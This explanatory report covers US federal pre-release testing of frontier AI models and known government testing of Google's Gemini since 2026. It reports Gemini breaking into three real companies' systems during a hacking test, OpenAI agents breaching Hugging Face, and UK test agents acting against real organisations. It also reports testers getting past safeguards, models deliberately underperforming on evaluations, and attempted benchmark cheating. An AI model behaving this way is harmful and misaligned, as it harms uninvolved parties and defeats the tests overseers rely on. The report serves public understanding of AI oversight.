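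CAISI may not have the resources to do the work. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, told CNN that CAISI has much less staff and computing power than the companies it tests, though she thought the new partnerships could bring it more resources. Transformer puts CAISI's 2026 funding at about $15 million. The UK institute has almost six times as much money and more than three times the staff. OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable list several flaws that the UK institute found and none that CAISI found. That comparison may be somewhat unfair, because CAISI's findings could be classified or could have been left out of the reports. But a shortage of staff and money would also explain the difference, and testing five companies' models takes more work than testing two.

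CAISI has no permanent basis in law, so an administration could abolish it. The AI Security and Innovation Act, which a House committee considered in late June, would write CAISI's role into law and raise its budget to $20 million. A more ambitious draft, the Great American AI Act, would authorize $100 million and require frontier companies to have a licensed outside auditor, though it would not require them to follow the auditor's recommendations.

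Defenders of the voluntary approach point to the government's expertise. Microsoft wrote that tests for national security risks depend on expertise that "is uniquely held" by bodies like CAISI and the agencies they work with. This is a strong argument for government testing, but not really for keeping it voluntary, because a compulsory test could use the same experts. The Business Software Alliance, an industry group whose members would be bound by a mandatory system, welcomed the agreements for bringing companies together "on a voluntary basis".

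Speed is a better argument for voluntary agreements. CAISI and a company can change what they test as soon as a new danger appears, while a law or regulation might take years. Companies can also fix flaws quickly. OpenAI repaired the ChatGPT Agent flaws within one business day of hearing about them, without anyone ordering it to.

The most interesting defense is about candor. Anthropic wrote that it gave government testers a list of its safeguards' known vulnerabilities and was in daily contact with them at critical times. OpenAI described similar work with the UK institute from May to August 2025. The testers got prototypes of safeguards, versions of models without some of their protections, and the private reasoning of the models that monitor for misuse. OpenAI also switched off the system that would normally have banned them for their attacks. They met with OpenAI's staff about once a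 week and submitted more than a dozen detailed reports. By the end, the UK institute found that getting past the full set of safeguards took sophisticated methods and would probably have set off enough warnings to get a real attacker banned.

A company might well be less open with a tester who could block its product. It would have a reason to hand over only what the law required and to have its lawyers check every message. Defenders can also point to OpenAI's conclusion that continuing work of this kind is worth more than a single test before launch. But both accounts come from companies that chose to cooperate, so they are weak evidence of how a reluctant company would behave. Openness also depends on trusting the tester with what it learns. That may have become harder by November 2026, when PBS News carried an Associated Press report, *AP sources* (2026), that CAISI's successor had been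 asked to report informally to a White House office.

Much of the disagreement depends on what kind of result people have in mind. When testers find a security flaw, the company usually wants to fix it, and the voluntary approach has worked well in the published cases. A company might be less willing to act if testers found a model too dangerous to release and fixing it meant losing months of sales to a competitor. There is no public case of CAISI reporting such a finding to a company under one of these agreements, so outsiders don't know whether a company would hold back a model in response.

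## Who controls federal testing since June 2026

Four weeks after Google DeepMind signed with CAISI, President Trump gave most decisions about early access to AI models to other parts of the government. His executive order of 2 June 2026 put the Treasury, the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security in charge of designing a new arrangement for the most capable models. NIST got an advisory role, and CAISI does not appear in the order. The White House has since drawn CAISI closer to itself, and the public now sees less of CAISI's work than in May.

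### What Trump ordered

Trump was due to sign an almost identical draft of the order in May, and the White House had invited leading AI executives, but it abruptly postponed the signing, according to Lennett (2026) in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. The Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House's cybersecurity office, had briefed OpenAI, Anthropic, Reflection AI and others on the plan to review models before release, Schwartz and Palazzolo reported in *White House Briefs AI Companies on Plan to Review Models Before Release*.

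The final text is in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Trump gave officials 60 days to produce two things. One was a classified process for testing models' "advanced cyber capabilities", with a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The other was a voluntary framework through which a developer can:

- ask the government whether a model still in development is above the threshold
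- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days
- help the government choose "trusted partners" that will also get the model early, to make critical infrastructure more secure

The 30 days in the order end when the company plans to release the model to the other trusted partners, although news reports usually count them back from the public release. If a company gave banks and utilities a model two weeks before the public got it, the government could have it 44 days before the public launch. Thirty days is also a maximum, so a company that offered three would still be within the terms. The order therefore leaves open how much time testers get, as NIST did when it announced its agreements.

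The order is mostly about cybersecurity, and the government wants models early partly to use them. Trump told the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse that finds software flaws and coordinates the fixes. He also told officials to help state authorities and operators such as rural hospitals and community banks get covered models where appropriate. The order's test would not cover a model that was dangerous only in biology. CAISI's agreements are broader and concern national security risks in general.

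These are the parts that Trump gave to each office in the section on frontier models:

| Office | Part in the new arrangement |
|---|---|
| Treasury, Pentagon and Homeland Security | Design the tests and the framework |
| Director of the National Security Agency (NSA) | Acts for the Pentagon in the design, and decides which models are covered |
| National Cyber Director and the president's science adviser | Advise on the design and on which models are covered |
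| Director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency | Acts for Homeland Security in the design, and advises on which models are covered |
| Commerce Department, through NIST's director | Advises on the design |
| CAISI | Not mentioned |

The director of the NSA, the government's electronic spying and code-breaking agency, therefore makes the most important single decision, which is whether a model is covered. In the 2024 tests of o1, the NSA only provided expert comment. Trump did not list NIST or the Commerce Department among those the director must consult about the decision. According to Senator Budd's letter, the director also decides when developers can see the classified assessments, but the wording is ambiguous because "such a determination" could refer only to the threshold.

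Trump added that nothing in the section authorizes a mandatory license or permit for releasing a model. Lawyers still told their clients to take the order seriously. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) called it "voluntary in form" but pointed to the substantial machinery behind it. The firm also described the order as the administration's first direct engagement with testing before release, which overlooks CAISI's work since 2025. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) suggested that developers consider whether to allow for the 30 days in their release schedules, and said the framework could become a foundation for more substantial oversight.

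### The unpublished framework

The administration negotiated the framework over the summer. By early July it was in talks with AI companies about voluntary standards for releasing advanced models, according to a Financial Times report covered in Stan's *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft. On 3 August a White House official said the framework had been ready by the 1 August deadline. The same official told Axios that a document being unclassified did not mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone" (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026).

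White House staff went through the framework with invited companies on 4 August. Most of what the public knows about its contents comes from people briefed on those meetings, who spoke to Axios. They said a covered model is closed (the company doesn't let others download it), has state-of-the-art abilities and poses national security risks. The framework doesn't clearly define the last two conditions. "National security risks" sounds wider than the order's cyber threshold, so the drafters may have brought biology and other dangers back in, but outsiders can't tell without the text.

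Several officials from different agencies are to share the review. They would keep the models in high-security environments and log in detail who uses them. Officials also encouraged companies to submit models as close to release as possible. This should make the results more accurate than those for o1 in 2024, which came from an unfinished version. But submitting a model later leaves the company less time to fix what the testers find.

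One reported term is that "employees would be limited from accessing models" during the 30 days. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, took this to mean the company's own employees, who would have to stop or reduce their use of the unreleased model while the government examined it. That would disrupt work at a company like Google, whose engineers could well be using a new model for their own work long before launch. But the term might refer to government employees. In the order, Trump asked for protections against insider risk when the government has access, and strictly limiting which officials can open a model would be an obvious way to provide them.

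The framework excludes open models, but this does not exempt Gemini, which is closed. Nolan pointed out that the exclusion leaves out the Chinese open models that worry Washington most. Some developers of open models feared that the exclusion would lead customers to prefer closed models that seemed to have government approval.

Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, quoted Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. The framework was still unpublished five weeks later, CBS News reported on 10 September in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The day before, in Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), 28 organizations from left and right had asked Trump to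 release it. They wanted to see the standards, the requirements and how the process works, but accepted that some parts might have to stay secret for confidentiality or national security.

Their main argument was that officials who see a model first may also be able to deny or restrict the public's access to it, and that the public should know on what grounds. They also argued that a framework known only to the largest companies would entrench those companies' models, and that Congress needed to see it before writing its own rules. Stan (2026) emphasized the point about competition in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*. The point is fair, though companies with less advanced systems will probably fall outside the framework for now. As its models improve, a smaller company mostly needs to know the threshold, which is the part the government has the best reason to hide.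 A published threshold could tell adversaries what the NSA considers dangerous, and companies might adjust their models to stay just below it.

The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued in early September to enforce a Freedom of Information Act request for the framework and the legal authority behind it, according to Semafor's Ashley Gold (2026), in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*. The government quickly handed over 132 pages, nearly all of them blacked out. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found little in them beyond the names of two officials involved in the discussions. Protect Democracy's lead counsel, Deana El-Mallawany, told him that this kind of secrecy was "fertile ground for corruption and autocratic abuse".

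The two sides reached an agreement later that month, but it didn't produce the framework. In early November the Office of the National Cyber Director wrote to the nonprofit declining to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. This secrecy helps a company by keeping competitors from seeing which of its models the government has examined. But a company that thinks officials have treated it unfairly can't point to a public rule they have broken.

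### Whether Google joined

Google probably takes part in the framework, but neither Google nor the government seems to have confirmed it. The most direct evidence is Nolan's article of 6 August, in which she wrote that Google was at the White House meeting and that the companies there "agreed to the proposed arrangement". Two days earlier, in the same magazine, Forlini had listed Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies as attending, but not Google. Her list may have been incomplete, since she relied on sources who knew about the meeting. Google had also commented on the draft, so it would be odd to leave the company out at the last step.

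The meaning of "agreed" is less clear. Staff met to review a document, and Forlini could not establish that day whether it was final. The companies may have signed something, or their representatives may simply not have objected. Three weeks later, the NSA's deputy director described the agency's part in the new program but did not say which companies were in it (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). Google's silence is hard to interpret because the company usually says little about government testers.

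The framework does not seem to replace the agreement Google DeepMind signed in May. That agreement covers joint research and tests before and after release, while the framework Trump ordered concerns a limited period before release. Google could therefore give CAISI a Gemini model that the NSA considers too weak to be covered by the framework, or let CAISI keep testing a model that has been on sale for months. For a covered model, the two arrangements overlap. CAISI's successor has some role in the framework, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), so the same staff may do much of the testing under both. No official has publicly explained how the work is divided.

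The biggest difference for Google is who gets the model. In May, Google DeepMind made an agreement with a small technical center that could bring in other agencies. Under the framework, officials from several agencies conduct the review, the NSA's director decides whether it applies, and the government has a say in which partners get the model next. According to DiMolfetta's headline, the NSA wants access to "all" AI models, well beyond the covered ones. Google asked in March 2025 for a single American test that other countries would accept, but it may now face two overlapping arrangements in Washington alone.

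### How voluntary testing acquired force

Calling the system voluntary did not stop the administration from restricting Anthropic's models in June. According to Forlini, it put export controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which effectively took them off the market, then worked with the company on security before letting them return. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, published in October 2026 by the national security law site Lawfare, dates the controls to 12 June, ten days after Trump signed an order disclaiming any licensing requirement.

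Export controls let the Commerce Department require a license before a company sends a technology abroad. A company that sells a model over the internet has customers, and often employees, from many countries. Cutting off only the foreign users may be so difficult that the company has to withdraw the model from everyone.

This did not contradict the text of the order. Trump wrote only that nothing "in this section" authorizes a license, and a later clause preserved agencies' existing legal powers, including the power over exports. A developer could therefore skip the voluntary framework without breaking any rule, but the government could still use those powers to restrict its model.

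OpenAI's case involved no known formal measure. Two White House offices asked the company to limit GPT-5.6 to approved partners, and the government then worked closely with it until the general launch on 9 July. By then OpenAI could see what had happened to Anthropic, which must have made the request harder to refuse. The White House had also used informal pressure before. In the spring it opposed Anthropic's plan to give more organizations access to the earlier Mythos model, according to Claims Journal's *Google, Microsoft to Give US Agency Early Access to AI Models* (2026).

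Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Nolan that the administration was creating a "de facto licensing regime" behind closed doors. Lawfare's analysis reached a similar conclusion. Thierer expected the result to be more arbitrary and burdensome than anything from the Biden administration, and the June cases support him on arbitrariness. A licensing law would normally set out what a company must show, how long officials have to decide and where the company can appeal. Anthropic had to negotiate these terms as it went. Still, two cases in one month, before the framework existed, are weak evidence of how the administration treats an ordinary release.

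There is no public sign that the government has restricted a Gemini model or asked Google to delay one. The nearest case is Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber, a model for finding and fixing software flaws. According to Forlini, Google said in July that it had given the government this model before release. Popa and Flynn (2026) wrote in *Introducing Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber* that only governments and trusted partners would get it at first, presenting this as Google's own precaution against misuse. The limited release looks much like what the White House asked of OpenAI. An informal request to Google might never have become public, but nothing indicates that there was one.

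The June cases change what Google's promise of access means. The Commerce Department holds the export power and also houses the testing body, so a company that gives the testers an unreleased model may be giving the department evidence for restricting it. But a company that cooperates early is less likely to have its model withdrawn after customers depend on it, which is probably the more expensive outcome.

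### The September request for self-policing

In September Trump called on the biggest AI developers to do "tremendous self-policing" under a legally nonbinding safety pact. The request followed alarming reports of AI systems escaping their makers' control, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News. The administration has not said how it will monitor whether companies keep their promises. It is also unclear how the pact relates to the framework or the agreements with CAISI.

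The request and the June order, which brought the NSA into testing, cover partly different dangers, though they seem to pull in opposite directions. The framework covers models that are nearly ready for release, but several of the year's worst incidents happened before that stage, inside the companies. An unreleased OpenAI model was involved when the company's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Nolan noted that many earlier proposals had overlooked companies' internal use of unreleased models. A government test in the last 30 days before release would come too late to prevent such an incident, so for now the public depends on the companies' own controls.

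This also limits what Google's promise of access can achieve. CAISI or the NSA might find that a finished Gemini model is dangerously good at hacking, but neither would necessarily know what an early version had done in Google's own test environment.

### The halt to publication

While other agencies gained influence over testing, CAISI's public reports remained paused for months. Officials had imposed the pause soon after the May agreement. Members of Congress began asking about it in August, and in November the Associated Press reported that the center had stopped publishing its research. The White House did not respond to the AP's specific questions about the center.

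For Google, the halt removes only a small risk, since CAISI already published little about American companies' unreleased models. The public's main loss is the reports on Chinese models, which also gave it the best view of CAISI's methods. Without them, outsiders have little basis for judging whether a private test of Gemini would be sound.

The center still releases some work through partners. In October, the data company Scale AI published DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions developed with the center. Many of them involve knowledge that could be used for either harmless or harmful purposes. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that Scale ran about 30 frontier models on it. They typically answered about half the questions correctly, and the best reached about 67%. The models usually answered even when they recognized that a question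 could have a harmful use. The government chose the subject, and Scale presented the results. Kelley's *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (2026) describes a separate platform for grading AI models, which NIST launched in July and which will use exclusive test data in selected areas.

A company can also publish what government testers found in its models, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2025. The public's best chance of seeing the results of a federal test of Gemini is therefore probably for Google to publish them.

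### Directors, money and a new name

Chris Fall replaced Collin Burns as director of CAISI in spring 2026 and resigned after a few months. The head of NIST has been acting director since then. The agreement is presumably still in force, but NIST had stressed that its terms were flexible, and flexible terms depend more than fixed ones on the people who apply them. Google could have to settle the same practical questions again with each new director.

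The center's budget is also very small for its task. The Associated Press put it at $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets, while Transformer put it at $15 million. Both outlets' comparisons imply a British budget of roughly $80 million to $90 million, so they disagree mainly about the American figure, perhaps because one counted money that the other left out. Even with $15 million, the staff will have to leave a lot untested, because they have to test several companies' models within 30 days each.

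The center became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in the autumn, though no exact date seems to be public. Reuters used the new name on 12 October, and FedScoop called the center "recently renamed" on 28 October. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI, according to the Associated Press, so the name doesn't mean the center now works only on machines smarter than people. Unlike Lutnick's renaming in 2025, this one came with no published mandate that would change what Google had agreed to.

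### Closer to the White House

The more consequential change is in who the center reports to. On 12 October Reuters relayed a report by The Information that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. A White House official said that problems coordinating with the Commerce Department had shown the need to bring the center's leaders closer to White House decision-making on AI. In November two former government officials told the Associated Press that people at the center had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. They were probably describing the same plan or its first steps.

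According to the same report, Commerce Secretary Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to manage the center jointly six months earlier. That would have been around April, so the two White House officials may already have been helping to run CAISI when Google DeepMind signed in May. Google may have known this, but the public did not, and NIST's announcement did not mention it.

In October, Trump also made Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, his AI czar, to coordinate the government's efforts to keep the American lead. The NSA decides which models are covered, so intelligence officials now hold two of the most influential positions in federal AI policy. They have expertise that CAISI lacks, particularly on hacking, but their agencies rarely publish what they find.

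Critics of the move fear that the White House will politicize the center's work, and that findings on cyberattacks or biological weapons might be softened to please the technology industry or not released. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told the Associated Press that she hoped for nonpartisan or bipartisan experts who serve the public. The Associated Press compared the center with the federal road safety agency, which crash-tests cars, analyzes the results and shares them with the public.

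Others think the center will gain from being near the president. It could become more prominent and perhaps get more money, though there is no sign of more money so far. The June decision on Anthropic's models gives this argument some weight. CAISI's testing seems to have hardly affected that decision, and testers whose bosses work in the White House might have a better chance of being heard.

The critics seem to have the stronger case on publication, but the move itself is not the main reason. Officials stopped the center's reports months before The Information described the plan, so being in the Commerce Department had not protected them. The risk to the content of the findings is harder to judge, because no public evidence shows that anyone has altered a result. An administration could play down a flaw in the model of a company it likes, or exaggerate one in the model of a company it is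 fighting, as the Pentagon was fighting Anthropic. Google would then have reason to care about its standing with the White House as well as Gemini's test scores.

### Bills in Congress

Several members of Congress want to settle by law who does the testing. The bipartisan FRONTIER Act would put oversight of the most advanced models under a civilian-led federal framework. Representative Lori Trahan, a co-sponsor, told Nolan that AI governance "belongs in a civilian agency, where it can be seen and questioned". By contrast, the June order gives the main decision to the NSA. The AI Security and Innovation Act and the Great American AI Act would build on CAISI and increase its budget.

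None of the three bills appears to have become law by early December 2026. Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends in early January will lapse. Supporters will then have to reintroduce it in the next Congress, where Democrats will control both houses, though Trump could still veto it.

A law would give Google a testing partner that a president could not abolish or rename by decree. To make the results public, Congress would also have to require publication, with exceptions for secrets about weapons and for flaws that a company has not yet fixed.

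## What is known of US testing of Gemini since the agreement

No federal law requires Google to disclose government tests of Gemini, so the public record since May 2026 depends mostly on what Google chooses to make public. Google said in July that it had given the government one Gemini model before release. In September, Axios reported that the company was taking part in the federal pre-release process with a second, much more important model. News outlets do not seem to have reported which agency tested either model or what it found.

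### The releases since May

Google had no new flagship model to submit for most of this period. According to Mills's *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4* (2026), chief executive Sundar Pichai said in May that the next major release would come in June, but the expected model, Gemini 3.5 Pro, never came out. Until the end of September, the company released smaller, cheaper models under the Flash name. Constellation Research's *Google launches new Gemini model trio, teases Gemini 4* (2026) covers three that Google launched on 21 July, and Google Cloud's *Deployment guidance for Gemini for Government* lists several more.

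| Model | Release in 2026 | US government role before release | Agency, subjects, length of access and result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5, 3.6, 3.7 and 3.8 Flash, and 3.5 Flash-Lite | Various dates; 3.6 Flash and 3.5 Flash-Lite on 21 July | None known | None known |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber | 21 July, at first only for governments and trusted partners | Had the model early, according to Google | Not reported |
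| Gemini 4 Argon | 30 September for selected partners, more widely about two weeks later | Google took part in the voluntary federal process | Not reported |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Announced 28 October | None known | None known |

The Google Cloud list shows which models support government security standards such as FedRAMP High, and it includes Argon and most of the Flash models. Those standards cover how a cloud service protects government data, so a model can meet them without anyone having checked whether it would help a user build a weapon.

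The early access to Flash Cyber may not have been for testing either, since the agency that received it could have wanted to use it to find and fix software flaws.

### Gemini 4 Argon

Gemini 4 Argon is the first flagship Gemini model since the agreement. Kavukcuoglu announced it on 30 September in *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) as a model for coding, office work and cyber defense. Google first released it only to selected cybersecurity partners, with no date for a public release, according to The Express Tribune's *Google announces Gemini 4 flagship AI model after months of delays* (2026). The wider release probably came around 13 October, when Google published Dragan and Popa's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026).

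Mills wrote in September that Google "is participating in the U.S. government's voluntary pre-release process". This almost certainly means the framework that the White House finalized in August, and it largely settles whether Google joined. Mills didn't name an agency or give any dates, subjects or findings. The framework gives several agencies a part in the review, so CAISI may not have done any of the work.

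Under the June order, the government can have a model for up to 30 days before the other trusted partners get it. For Argon, that period would have started on 31 August at the earliest, about six weeks before the wider release. But Mills used the present tense on the day the partners got the model, which suggests the government had not finished. She also reported that Google would expand access "after additional testing", but did not say who would do it. The federal review may therefore have continued into October, though the main evidence for this is the tense of one verb.

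The framework reportedly limits employees' access, and Axios' article also offers some evidence of whether that means the company's employees or the government's. Tulsee Doshi, who leads Gemini products at Google DeepMind, told Mills that Google's staff had tried out Argon "in recent weeks" and that many relied on it for their hardest coding and research problems. The remark doesn't help if the government's review had only just started, but if the government was examining Argon in those same weeks, the limit either applies to government employees or is much looser than it sounds.

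Zorz (2026) reports in *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws* that Google gave its first partners, a group of trusted defenders, a version of Argon without the cyber guardrails (safeguards against use in hacking) that the public version would have. In May, NIST left open whether Google supplies CAISI with reduced-safeguard models. A company that will give such a model to private organizations has little obvious reason to refuse it to a government tester, but this is not evidence that Google supplied one.

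Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*, published in October 2026, runs to more than 90 pages, compared with six for the first model card of Gemini 2.5 Pro. It has three sections, each about a page long, on independent external testing for misuse. They cover hacking, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The report also has a general section on external testing and another on work with other third parties. Private companies do this kind of testing as well as governments, so the existence of these sections is not by itself evidence that the US government tested the model.

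Google's assessment of whether Argon had reached its thresholds for loss of control has no section on external testing, though outsiders may still have looked at the subject under the general heading. An outside check would be particularly useful here because the report's conclusions are partly matters of judgment, including its conclusion that AI is automating some parts of AI research but has not significantly sped it up from end to end.

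The weapons chapter also has a section on "evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance", meaning that a model recognizes a test and does worse on purpose. This would be a problem for CAISI too, because its testers might have no way to tell that a capable model had scored low deliberately, particularly if they had only a few days with it.

### Gemini 4 Carbon

Google announced Carbon two weeks after Argon's wider release, and the new model is stronger in the capabilities at issue in the federal process. Deutscher (2026) reports in *Google debuts flagship Gemini 4 Carbon model with cybersecurity upgrades* that Carbon easily beat the previous record on SEC-bench Pro, which measures how well a model finds weak points in complex software. Carbon is also better than Argon at fixing the flaws it finds. Google planned to offer it later that week through its Fairwind Program, which gives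 organizations such as internet providers early access so they can repair their own systems.

If Argon was capable enough for the federal process, Carbon presumably was too. No US test of Carbon is known, but one probably took place without being disclosed. The process is voluntary, though, so Google could have skipped it. A full 30-day review would have required Google to hand over Carbon around the beginning of October, when Argon had only just reached its first partners. The government would then have been examining two flagship Gemini models at once, along with whatever OpenAI and Anthropic had submitted. Officials had also asked for models as close to release as possible, so a much shorter review seems more likely.

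Google did publish its own results for Carbon. In one, Carbon blocked every simulated attack in Gray Swan's benchmark for agent hijacking, according to Deutscher. This looks like a large improvement on Gemini 2.5 Pro, which came last in Gray Swan's 2025 competition, though a benchmark is easier to withstand than attackers who adapt. Google also reported that Carbon tried and failed to cheat on 0.4% of the questions in Terminal-Bench 4.0, a coding benchmark, and that internal teams saw nearly 80% fewer alerts about misaligned behavior.

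It would be useful for a government tester to check claims like these. The number of alerts is especially hard for an outsider to interpret, because it depends on what Google's monitoring counts as misaligned and what the teams were using the model for.

### How much Google could disclose

A developer can say quite a lot about a CAISI test without revealing any secrets. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) includes such a disclosure from one developer, most likely OpenAI, since Microsoft's red team is among the testers. The disclosure covers:

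- the names of nine outside testers, including CAISI and the UK institute
- CAISI's subjects: "cyber, biological, and chemical capabilities and safeguards"
- the longest continuous access that any outside tester had before release, which was more than two weeks and at most three

It is unclear whether CAISI was the tester with the longest access. The disclosure shows that CAISI tested the model and roughly what the test covered, but it doesn't include the findings.

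OpenAI disclosed more about the ChatGPT Agent work, describing the flaws CAISI found and its own fixes. A company can comfortably disclose a flaw once it has fixed it, but an unfavorable result on biological weapons would be much harder to publish, and the government might well object.

Google could give the same basic facts about Argon in two sentences: which agency had the model, for how many days, which subjects it tested, and which safeguards were switched off. These facts wouldn't help an attacker much. The published descriptions of the agreement and the framework don't forbid releasing them, but the full texts are secret, so Google may have accepted limits that outsiders don't know about. CAISI's work with OpenAI predates the framework, so it is only a rough guide to what companies can say now.

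CAISI's results on Gemini could also be published through UK AISI, if CAISI is allowed to share them. UK AISI has published a joint preliminary assessment with CAISI of the hacking abilities of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, and Google's memorandum with UK AISI provides for joint publications.

### The double-blind pilot

On 27 August 2026 Google announced a method that could make secret government tests easier. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes a pilot in which outside evaluators test a Gemini Flash Lite model with confidential questions. The method hides the questions from Google and the model's weights from the evaluators.

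Under the usual arrangement, one side has to trust the other. If the evaluator sends its questions to Google's servers, Google could in principle keep them and train a later model on them, which would make that model's scores meaningless. Google says contracts and a policy of not logging the questions have long protected against this, but the evaluator has to trust that this is true. If Google instead hands over the model's weights, a thief could steal them or a careless employee could leak them.

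The pilot uses Confidential Space, a Google Cloud service that runs programs inside an enclave, a sealed part of a computer whose memory stays encrypted even from whoever operates the machine. Systems of this kind generally work as follows:

1. The two sides agree on a program that will run the test, and on what it may report at the end.
2. Google encrypts the model's weights and the evaluator encrypts its questions. Each side keeps its own key.
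3. The program starts inside the enclave. The system then produces a signed statement with a digital fingerprint of the program, so that both sides can check that nobody has changed it.
4. If the fingerprint is right, each side releases its key to the enclave, but not to the other side.
5. The program decrypts the weights and the questions inside the enclave and runs the test.
6. Only the results that the two sides agreed on leave the enclave.

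Step 3 does most of the work. Without it, Google could promise to run one program and actually run another that copied the questions.

The enclave is in Google's own cloud, so the evaluator still has to trust the design of the service and its chips. A fingerprint of the program also doesn't prove that the model inside is the one Google will release. To check that, the evaluator would need a fingerprint of the weights and a way to compare it with the public version.

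The method seems best suited to a fixed set of questions whose answers a program can grade. It would be less convenient for work like CAISI's on ChatGPT Agent, where the developer needs the details to fix a flaw. An evaluator can give the company the details afterwards, but then those questions are no longer secret.

Google's partners in the pilot are Singapore's AI Safety Institute, OpenMined, AVERI and MLCommons, none of which is a US government body. Isaac and colleagues wrote that the protection matters especially for sensitive tests, "such as those used for cybersecurity or by government bodies". It would be useful to CAISI and the NSA because a question about weapons can itself reveal what the government knows. The method might let them ask Gemini such questions without Google seeing them. They would probably still need computers approved for classified material, and a commercial cloud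 enclave does not automatically qualify.

The pilot is also small. It used Flash Lite, one of Google's lighter models, and the method could be slower or more expensive for a flagship like Argon. Google has not announced that any government used the method on Gemini 4.

### The break-ins during a May test

In September Google confirmed that Gemini had entered the systems of three real companies during a hacking test in May 2026, the month of the CAISI agreement. A private company, Irregular, ran the test, and there is no public sign that CAISI was involved.

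Irregular had built the exercise around a fictional company, according to Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026). The company's name accidentally overlapped with a real internet domain, and some test environments had internet access that they were not supposed to have. In one run, Gemini tried passwords until it got into a real system. In two others, it found login details in public code repositories and used them to enter other companies' systems.

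Google said that Gemini stopped once it determined that the systems belonged to real companies. It said the incidents caused no damage and were not a case of misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its makers didn't intend. Kerns (2026), in *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*, likewise blamed human error and reported that Gemini apparently took no information from the systems.

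Google's explanation is plausible, because the model had been told to attack a company and encountered a real one. It also counts in the model's favor that it stopped, although only after it had broken in. A human security tester unsure whether a system was part of the job would be expected to check first, and a model that attacks before checking is dangerous even with good intentions.

It is not known whether or when Google told US authorities. Heather Adkins, its vice president of security engineering, said Google had made sure the three companies knew. Irregular also said it had notified the affected parties. In Xinhua's report of their statements, neither Adkins nor Irregular mentioned a government agency. The public learned of the incidents about four months later, when The Wall Street Journal reported them and Google confirmed the report. Sabin (2026) noted in *Google is the latest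 AI lab with a security testing mishap* that Google had until then been one of the few AI developers not to have disclosed a security lapse.

During those four months, Google commented on the draft federal framework and officials decided how to test models for hacking. This information would have been useful to those officials. Google may well have given it to them privately, perhaps through CAISI, but the agreement's announced terms do not require the company to report incidents.

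Government testers can make the same kind of mistake. UK AISI disclosed that during one of its routine hacking tests, AI agents took "sustained, unsanctioned action" against real people and organizations. Classified test environments may reduce this risk, since they normally have no connection to the public internet.

### What the law makes Google disclose

Google's framework for severe risks says that developers should involve external parties "where required or appropriate". Google published that wording in version 3.1, in April 2026. Its October report on Argon still uses that version's two kinds of threshold, critical and tracked capability levels. "Required" could cover laws that oblige a company to involve outsiders, but the main state law now in force requires only disclosure.

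That law is California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. Its strictest duties apply to developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, the same compute threshold as in Biden's 2023 order. Google's revenue is far above $500 million. Its flagship models very probably exceed the compute threshold, though some of the Flash models could be below it.

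Such a developer has to publish a safety framework that explains, among other things, how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When it releases a new frontier model, it also has to publish a summary of its assessments of those risks, the results, and how much third-party evaluators were involved. It doesn't have to use outside evaluators, so it could comply by reporting that it used none.

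This duty may or may not cover a test by CAISI or the NSA. A government agency is a third party in the ordinary sense, and Google would find it hard to defend a summary that left out a federal test that had shaped its own assessment. But the duty is tied to assessments that the company makes under its own framework, so Google could argue that a separate federal review is the government's assessment. Even if the duty does cover federal tests, Google might satisfy the requirement to describe "the extent" of involvement by saying that government bodies took part, without naming them.

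SB 53 also lets a company black out information to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with federal law. The company must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow. Classified findings about Gemini would clearly qualify for removal. But Google cannot invent a favorable test, because the law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

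SB 53 separately requires developers to report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, but the May break-ins probably fell outside this requirement. The definition covers cases such as a loss of control that causes death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk that has come true, and a model that deceives its developer in a way that makes catastrophe materially more likely. According to Google, Gemini mistook real companies for test targets and did no damage. Even if a reportable incident occurred during a federal test, the report would go to the state office, which can legally withhold it from the public.
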